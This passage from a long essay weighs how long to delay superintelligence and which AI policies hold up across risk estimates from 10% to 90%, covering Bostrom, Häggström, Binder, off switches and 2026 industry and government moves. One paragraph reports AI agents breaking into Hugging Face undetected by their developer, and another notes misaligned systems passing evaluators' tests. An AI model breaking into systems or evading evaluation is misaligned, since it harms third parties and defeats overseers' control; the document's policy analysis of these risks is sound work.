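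The remaining risk would also be very high by ordinary standards. If the risk starts at 50% in this scenario, a 1.3-year pause lowers it to 26% at launch. Bostrom considers a version in which researchers test the system repeatedly and time the launch based on the results. Across his eight scenarios, the average risk at launch is still between 4% and 21%.

### Other ways to live longer

The surgery comparison assumes the patient has no other treatment. Several readers suggest medicine that slows ageing, or cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them later. One complains that Bostrom models the speed of safety work in great detail but never estimates the chance that people will live much longer without superintelligence.

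Bostrom calculates that if mortality fell to the level of a healthy 20-year-old's as soon as the system existed, the best pause in the scenario above would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years at a starting risk of 50%, and from 6.3 to 18 years at 80%. He adds that expecting such a breakthrough is enough for a longer delay to make sense.

He told readers that progress against ageing has been slow, although AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He thinks there is a decent chance that cryonics already works, but hardly anyone signs up for it. These are reasons to doubt that other treatments will arrive soon, but they aren't enough to estimate the missing probability. They also suggest spending far more on research into ageing and preservation while safety work continues, which would be cheap compared with the risks in the model.

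### Eight billion patients

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent, even though a patient agrees to her own surgery. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to consent would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

In an earlier paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge with you and your family in the car. The jump would save five minutes and carry a 1% risk of killing everyone. The example clearly shows that the driver should ask first. It is less useful against Bostrom's arithmetic, because the jump is a bad trade even without a theory of consent. For someone with 40 years left, a 1% risk of death reduces life expectancy by almost five months,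 far more than the five minutes saved.

Forum readers raised similar objections, and Bostrom answered that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the trade-offs. He also expects the actual decision to come from a process that is less than fully legitimate, so he thinks the useful question is how people might influence it. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it leaves open who would be entitled to act on the result.

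Consent matters even more because the eight billion people affected have different interests. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch, so giving priority to the worst off would shorten the delay. His assumptions also imply that many others should want to wait. He expects a successful launch to give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, so even a successful launch would not lower the chance of dying next year for someone who already is one. If the risk is 20% and falling by 10% a year, launching now increases life expectancy only for people with more than about a 2.7% chance of dying within the year. In rich countries, these are mostly people over 70. If everyone voted only on their own life expectancy, a large majority would vote to wait.

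Häggström also thinks the model misrepresents what people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but a study that Bostrom cites suggests that many old people would be reluctant to risk the time they have left. In that study, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Bostrom uses the study to show that life is still valuable in old age.

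Häggström also complains that if critics call the advice reckless, Bostrom can reply that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for choosing to publish that analysis first. Bostrom told a reader that ethics may be complicated enough to study one part at a time, and conceded that others might well quote the paper without its qualifications. He sometimes omits them himself, as when he states in the conclusion that surgery is the appropriate comparison without adding that this holds only if future generations don't count.

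### When future generations count

Most people care at least a little about what happens after their death. Concern for children and grandchildren favours waiting, but Bostrom thinks concern for parents and grandparents roughly cancels it out. That can't be true of concern for people who haven't been born yet, because none of them is waiting for a cure.

The reader who corrected the table also calculated how long people would wait if they gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the delay grows from 8 months to 11 years. Average life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from 18.6% to about 6%. Every delay in Bostrom's basic table grows to at least four years. If people gave up half their life expectancy, every delay would be at least 28 years.

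The same reader also tests the person-affecting view another way. In a footnote, Bostrom lets p stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, so a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone scores the same as one that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years. The reader finds the certain deaths horrible, but thinks the gamble is even worse because it will probably leave nobody to have children. Bostrom replied that his simplest model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that raising it doesn't make the risk acceptable. He also thinks that killing people by lottery may be different from allowing a technology to develop. But anyone who agrees that the gamble is worse is counting something besides the people alive today.

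Bostrom says governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. This is probably true, but a government can give future people less weight and still give them some. A politician who cares far more about today's voters than about their great-grandchildren may still think it would be a disaster if those great-grandchildren were never born.

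Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, starts from the opposite assumption, that all that matters is whether humanity survives to realise its potential. Waiting makes the launch safer but leaves humanity exposed to other causes of extinction, such as engineered diseases, which a successful superintelligence would prevent. If b is the yearly risk of extinction from those causes, and g is again the rate at which the launch gets safer, humanity should launch once the risk falls to

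p = b/(b + g).

This formula is almost the same as Bostrom's, but it uses the yearly risk that humanity dies out instead of the yearly risk that a person dies. In Binder's example, the background risk is 0.1% a year and the launch risk falls by 10% a year, which gives a threshold of about 1%. In Bostrom's model, the threshold is 18.6% when launch risk falls at the same rate. The next table applies both formulas to three starting risks.

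| Starting risk | Delay if only living people count | Delay if only humanity's survival counts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 22 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 38 years |
| 90% | 15 years | 43 years |

At this speed of progress, someone who cares only about humanity's survival should want a delay of decades at any p(doom) between 10% and 90%. How long a delay is worth depends more on whether future people count than on where p(doom) falls in that range.

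Under Binder's model, launching can still be the better choice even when it is dangerous. If safety work reduced the risk by only 0.1% a year, the same as the yearly background risk, the threshold would be 50%. If safety work achieved nothing and the background risk never went away, humanity would eventually die out without superintelligence, so any chance of a successful launch would be better than none. A long delay is therefore worthwhile only if people use it to make the launch safer or to reduce the other dangers.

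Governments may also launch AI too early from humanity's point of view. A government that sees a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war would accept a launch risk of about 9%. Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique could sometimes increase the danger, for example by lowering the risk from 15% to 5%, which is low enough for that government but too high for humanity. But in the model, the government would otherwise have launched a few years later, when the risk had fallen to 9%. The technique makes things worse only if something else, such as an international agreement, would have stopped the government in those years.

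## Policies that hold up from 10% to 90%

How long to delay superintelligence depends on p(doom), the speed of safety work and whether future people count. People are unlikely to agree on any of these soon, and governments and companies have to act in the meantime. They can look for robust policies, whose expected benefits outweigh their downsides at every p(doom) from 10% to 90%. People can support a robust policy together even if they think each other's estimates are absurd.

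### A test with two numbers

Suppose a policy removes a fraction f of the risk from AI but adds c percentage points of risk from something else, such as a war over enforcement or a lasting tyranny. If all these catastrophes are equally bad, and p is the risk from AI in percentage points, the policy lowers the total risk by

f × p − c.

A policy does more good than harm when p, the probability of an AI catastrophe, is above c/f, where f is the fraction of that risk the policy removes and c is the probability of other catastrophes it adds. The table uses invented figures to compare a long halt with the ability to halt on demand. The halt removes half the risk from AI but adds 10 percentage points of risk from other catastrophes. The ability to halt removes only a tenth of the AI risk and adds half a percentage point of other risk.

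| Policy | Net gain at 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Worth having if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long halt | −5 | +15 | +35 | 20% |
| Ability to halt | +0.5 | +4.5 | +8.5 | 5% |

(If the two dangers are independent, some of the added catastrophes would happen in worlds that AI would have destroyed anyway, and the halt becomes worthwhile at about 18% instead of 20%.)

The halt fails the test, although at 90% it does four times as much good as the ability to halt. A policy that fails the test can still be right, but its supporters first have to persuade people that the risk is high enough. For a halt, they have to persuade people that p(doom) is above 20%. For the ability to halt, the threshold is only 5%.

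In both rows the benefit grows with p and the downside stays the same, so it's enough to check the policy at 10%. That check isn't enough when f changes with the level of risk. On the success curve, work that adds 0.2 to the log-odds of survival removes about 17% of a 10% risk but only about 2% of a 90% risk. If the work had a downside of half a point, its net gain would be 1.2 points at 10%, 4.5 at 50% and 1.4 at 90%. With a downside of 1.8 points, it would be barely worthwhile at 90% and harmful at 10%.

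Half a percentage point of catastrophe risk amounts to 40 million expected deaths, and a measure that only costs money or delays a product by a month will usually do far less harm.

### Being able to stop

Barnett and Scher use the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand. They want one because they expect humanity to need it, but they think even people who see no reason for a halt should agree that humanity ought to be able to stop if it decides to. Governments would have to monitor and evaluate AI development, enforce restrictions on it and have an emergency plan. Barnett and Scher add that the same abilities would help against terrorism and other threats to national security.

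The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that building the switch loses only half a point. That figure is plausible only if governments would reserve the switch for cases where it does more good than harm, and they might not. Suppose building it creates a 20% chance of the long halt in the table, however large the risk really is. The switch's expected gain is then a fifth of the halt's, minus half a point for building it. That is −1.5 points at 10%, +2.5 at 50% and +6.5 at 90%, so the switch is worth having only if p is above 25%.

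Someone with a low estimate who expects a frightened government to stop AI too early and for too long has a sensible reason to oppose an off switch. The best way to address this concern is to agree beforehand on who can order a stop, what evidence they need and when the order expires. If a stop ends after three months unless governments renew it, a false alarm does much less harm than a long halt would.

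Parts of an off switch already exist. In 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were unavailable for several weeks because of US export controls, Fortune (2026) reports. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided that it had similar capabilities. The US government can evidently keep a finished model from customers, but these restrictions applied only to release, and a company could still train a model and use it internally. An off switch would also have to cover training and internal use, and it would have to apply in other countries.

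### Cheaper measures

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) is the best evidence that some policies suit very different expectations about AI. Two of its five authors expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity did. The other three, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress speeds up dramatically once AI systems automate AI research. All five support alignment research, independent audits, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government. They also agree that current AI systems should not control nuclear weapons, data centres or other critical systems.

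Outside evaluators can check whether a company does what it claims to do. At a p(doom) of 10%, these checks are useful for catching ordinary carelessness. At 90%, they may matter mainly because companies and countries won't keep an agreement to slow down unless somebody can verify it. Evaluators can fail because they see too little, because they have no power to stop anything even if they see everything, or because a misaligned system passes their tests. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI systems to remain misaligned in ways that evaluations often miss, so they want people to treat every system as possibly misaligned.

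Reporting incidents takes little effort and helps other developers avoid the same mistake, but a company can only report incidents it knows about. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). A duty to report would have achieved little in those four days unless OpenAI also had a duty to monitor its agents.

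Better security makes it harder to steal a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run a copy. People who worry mainly about criminals should want this as much as people who worry about extinction, and a halt would achieve little if thieves could continue the work with a stolen model. But security can conflict with openness. Deterrence by threats of sabotage depends on countries being able to see into one another's projects, which very good security would prevent. Kapoor and colleagues also think that rapid AI progress in secret could be catastrophic, so a company with excellent security still needs to give evaluators access.

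Funding for alignment research passes the test on the figures above, with the largest gain in the middle of the range. *Common Ground* supports several kinds of this research, including work on what happens inside models and on how people can supervise systems that outperform them. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author, who wrote it with Narayanan and Kapoor, think other controls will fail as AI becomes superhuman, so alignment is essential. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other controls to help manage AI's effects. Research fails the test if it mainly makes AI more capable, so funders have to look at individual projects.

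Monitoring large computing clusters leaves ordinary users alone, but it works only while training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to hide. One commenter on a post about p(doom) thinks that if human-level AI needed only a $50 million training run and a few published ideas, perhaps no policy would be enough. If training is going to become that cheap, the case for starting now is stronger, because inspectors could use the years when clusters are still easy to find. But monitoring is the part of an off switch that a government could most easily abuse, by inspecting its rivals' computers and exempting its own.

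The *Common Ground* essay doesn't list cluster monitoring or an off switch, so it is evidence of agreement only on the milder measures. Narayanan and Kapoor also use part of a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, to explain why a middle ground with *AI 2027* is hard to find.

### What people agreed to in 2026

The closest thing to a public request for an off switch is *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter signed by 1,134 AI company employees in July 2026. The signers included Amodei and two of Anthropic's other founders, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signers later rose to 1,224. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

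The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause. People could therefore sign it whether or not they wanted to slow down yet, which is how a robust policy ought to work. This also limits what can be inferred from the signatures. Fortune calls the wording careful and slightly vague, and someone who supports "tools" in general may object to an inspector in her own data centre. The letter doesn't commit the signatories or their employers to anything.

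Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem the letter was meant to address. Many people in the industry think progress may soon have to slow, but no company can slow down alone without falling behind its competitors.

Amodei proposed a way to begin in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, sets out three steps:

- Companies give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks.
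- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and take the difficulty of checking compliance seriously.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second depends on other companies and in some cases governments, because parts of it are legally difficult, and the third depends on China. Amodei thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if people spent it on alignment.

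Sam Altman agreed that AI development needs pacing and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right," which doesn't commit his company to anything. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply endorses the whole plan.

Three months later, even the first step was incomplete. Thezvi reports that the companies have let evaluators in but not given them the full access an employee would have, partly to protect intellectual property. The policy seemed to have almost no downside before anyone had to carry it out.

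In June, Trump signed an order reviving government review of powerful models before their release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised it, according to Fortune (2026), and the Democratic senator Mark Warner welcomed it with some criticism. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days for each review, but after the industry objected, the signed order gave it 30, PPC Land reports. People with very different politics could support the review, but the industry resisted when it could noticeably delay releases.

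On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law. Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel with China for AI incidents, along with further talks, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding after an accident, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

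State laws bind companies. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. But thezvi says Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and treats a separate one as the real one, and he thinks a determined company could game any required risk report without much difficulty.

The lawmakers behind what they call the three strongest state laws evidently don't think those laws are enough. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they asked the companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately and wrote that coordinated pacing is probably the only thing that can prevent a catastrophe.

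Much of the agreement in 2026 was about what somebody else should do. Employees were asking Washington to act, while legislators were asking the companies. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI.

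In November, Amodei went further and proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a general pacing of frontier AI development. The first three are close to the modest measures that pass the test. The other two would sacrifice or at least delay some of AI's benefits, so whether they pass at 10% depends on how strict the limits are.

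### Whether estimates predict policy views

The surveys suggest that people's policy preferences depend only loosely on their p(doom), which helps explain agreement like this. In the latest AI Impacts survey, about half of the researchers put the risk at 10% or more, but only about a third preferred slower development. If the same people had answered both questions, at least about a third of those with high estimates would not have chosen a slower pace. Far more researchers wanted additional safety research, so its supporters must have included many people with low estimates.

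In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, a larger share than would agree on any one estimate of the risk. But experts can agree with this, or say they want more safety research, without giving anything up.

People disagree about whether a given p(doom) is alarming. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because hers was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite her in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in AI as Normal Technology, but would reserve the word "optimist" for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower. They also mention that a follow-up to the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on existential risk traced many of the disagreements between forecasters to differences in worldview that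 go beyond AI. If that is right, two people could agree on every technical question and still disagree about p(doom) for years, so it makes sense for them to discuss policies in the meantime.

### When the two ends want different things

People who agree on measures that sacrifice little can still disagree on those that sacrifice a lot. On the figures in the first table, someone at 10% should oppose the long halt and someone at 90% should strongly support it. Richard Ngo had this conflict in mind when he doubted that people at 10% and people above 80% were still natural allies. They can still work together on evaluators while disagreeing about a halt.

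Some proposals between the two may pass the test. About 0.8% of people die each year, so even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, a one-year pause would lead to the deaths of at most about 0.8% of people. To be worthwhile, the pause has to remove 8% of the risk for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, and about 1% of the risk for someone who puts it at 90%. A pause with no plan for using the time might not achieve even the smaller reduction, but 8% seems plausible with good models to study and evaluators already in place.

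People with very high estimates also object that moderate measures are far too weak. On the invented figures, the ability to halt cuts a 90% risk only to 81%. Six measures that each removed a tenth of the remaining risk would cut a 90% risk to 48% and a 10% risk to about 5%. A cautious government might be satisfied with 5%, but 48% is still close to a coin flip, and the true figure would probably be higher because evaluators, incident reports and audits catch many of the same problems.

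This is a good reason for someone at 90% to want more than the robust policies, but it's no reason to oppose them unless they get in the way. They might, if politicians pass a mild law and decide that they have dealt with the problem. At 90%, the ability to halt gains 8.5 points and a long halt gains 35. Passing a measure as useful as the first is a mistake only if it lowers the chance of a long halt by more than

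8.5 ÷ 35 = 24 percentage points.

If a halt has only a 5% chance, that chance can fall by at most five percentage points. The worry becomes serious when a halt has a realistic chance, and even then an off switch should make a halt more likely. More than 50,000 people have endorsed a 2025 open letter for a moratorium on superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety, and they can support inspections of data centres without giving up on a moratorium.

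Whether a federal AI law holds up across this range depends partly on its wording. Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed, and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Thezvi strongly agrees, though he is much less confident than Amodei that anyone can build superintelligence safely. If the same law stopped states from adding stricter rules, people who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% might lose little, but people who put it at 90% would lose the chance to ask states for more.

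### Asking for a policy instead of a number

Yudkowsky wishes people would stop exchanging p(doom) figures. He suggests a different question, quoted in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*: "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" He objects that people with the same number can have completely different pictures of the problem, that few people have the training to state such a probability meaningfully, and that the number works socially like an astrological sign. Neel Nanda, who gave a figure of at least 10% in 2026, had earlier refused to give an interviewer one because he thought exchanging such numbers made them seem more important than they are.

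Asking people which policies they want reveals disagreements that their probability estimates don't show. Two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 50% might answer "evaluators in every company" and "a permanent treaty between the United States and China", and they would know at once what they disagree about. One reader recalls an argument about free speech that made no progress until he described the rules he wanted on social media, and then both sides quickly agreed.

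Other readers find the question hard to answer. It doesn't specify whose policy it means, and a law in one country is very different from a treaty or a change of mind among 20 leading researchers. It also treats prevention as all or nothing. One reader asks whether a sufficient policy has to reduce the risk to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero. Suggested thresholds include the level at which AI would no longer be civilisation's top priority, and roughly the background risk of nuclear war.

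To bring the risk from AI down to 5%, someone who estimates it at 10% has to halve it, while someone who estimates it at 90% has to remove 94% of it. The long halt in the first table is therefore sufficient for the first person but far from sufficient for the second. Although the halt would meet the first person's target, by her own estimates it would do more harm than good, because it adds 10 percentage points to the risk of other catastrophes.

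A commenter compares the question to asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would prevent Germany from invading France for 50 years. He would rather ask which policies best support peace, and how. For AI, that means asking how much each policy lowers the risk and what its downsides are, which again requires probabilities. Another reader says the most useful probabilities are those of a bad outcome under a particular set of precautions. Yudkowsky's first objection to p(doom) is that it usually leaves out such conditions, so he and this reader may not disagree much.

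### Whether the estimates are too unreliable to use

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay challenges every argument that starts from a p(doom), high or low. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. She can point to similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. She can rely on a theory, as astronomers do with asteroids, but nobody has one for superintelligence. Or she can use her own judgement, but judgements differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while three-quarters of the expert forecasters put it at 1% or less.

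Titotal similarly argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that counting deaths caused by AI so far would probably suggest a tiny risk of extinction, but the count would describe today's systems, and people are worried about later ones.

Track records don't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. With a standard scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. This is a strong argument against anyone who claims to distinguish a 1% risk from a one-in-a-million risk. It has less force against estimates between 10% and 90%, because it takes few forecasts to expose someone who says 90% about things that happen 10% of the time. The main difficulty in that range is the lack of comparable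 events, since skill at predicting elections may not carry over to superintelligence.

They also argue, on grounds of legitimacy, that a democratic state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They conclude that governments should avoid restricting AI development and adopt policies that work across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

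This test is stricter than the one above. When p is close to zero, f × p − c is negative for any policy with c above zero, so a policy can pass only if its other benefits exceed c. Security passes easily because it also keeps out ordinary criminals, and incident reporting passes because it helps engineers fix ordinary faults. The ability to halt loses half a point unless its uses against terrorism and other threats are worth that much, and a long halt fails completely.

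Replying on AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander argues that if nobody knows the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, let alone that they would make an existential catastrophe more likely, as their essay claims. He is happy to look for policies that help when the risk is negligible, but asks whether they shouldn't also help when it is high. This seems right, because a government that rejects a policy worth having above 5% is acting as though the risk were below 5%, even if it never names a figure. Another commenter argues more generally that preparing for one future often leaves people worse prepared for another, so any choice of priorities reflects a view of what is likely.

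Unreliable estimates are less of a problem for this test than for most uses of p(doom), because both policies in the first table are worthwhile whether the risk is 30% or 80%. But the result also depends on f and c, which are guesses too. At a risk of 10%, the ability to halt passes only if it removes more than a twentieth of the risk. If it removed 3%, there would be a net loss of 0.2 points.

Researchers can at least collect evidence about some of these guesses. A company could let a small team secretly break its safety rules to see how often the embedded evaluators notice. Governments could rehearse a stop and time how long it takes to shut down every large training run in a country. If the evaluators miss most of the planted violations, or the stop takes six months, that would be a good reason to lower f before anyone relies on it, though neither exercise would measure how many catastrophes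 a policy prevents.
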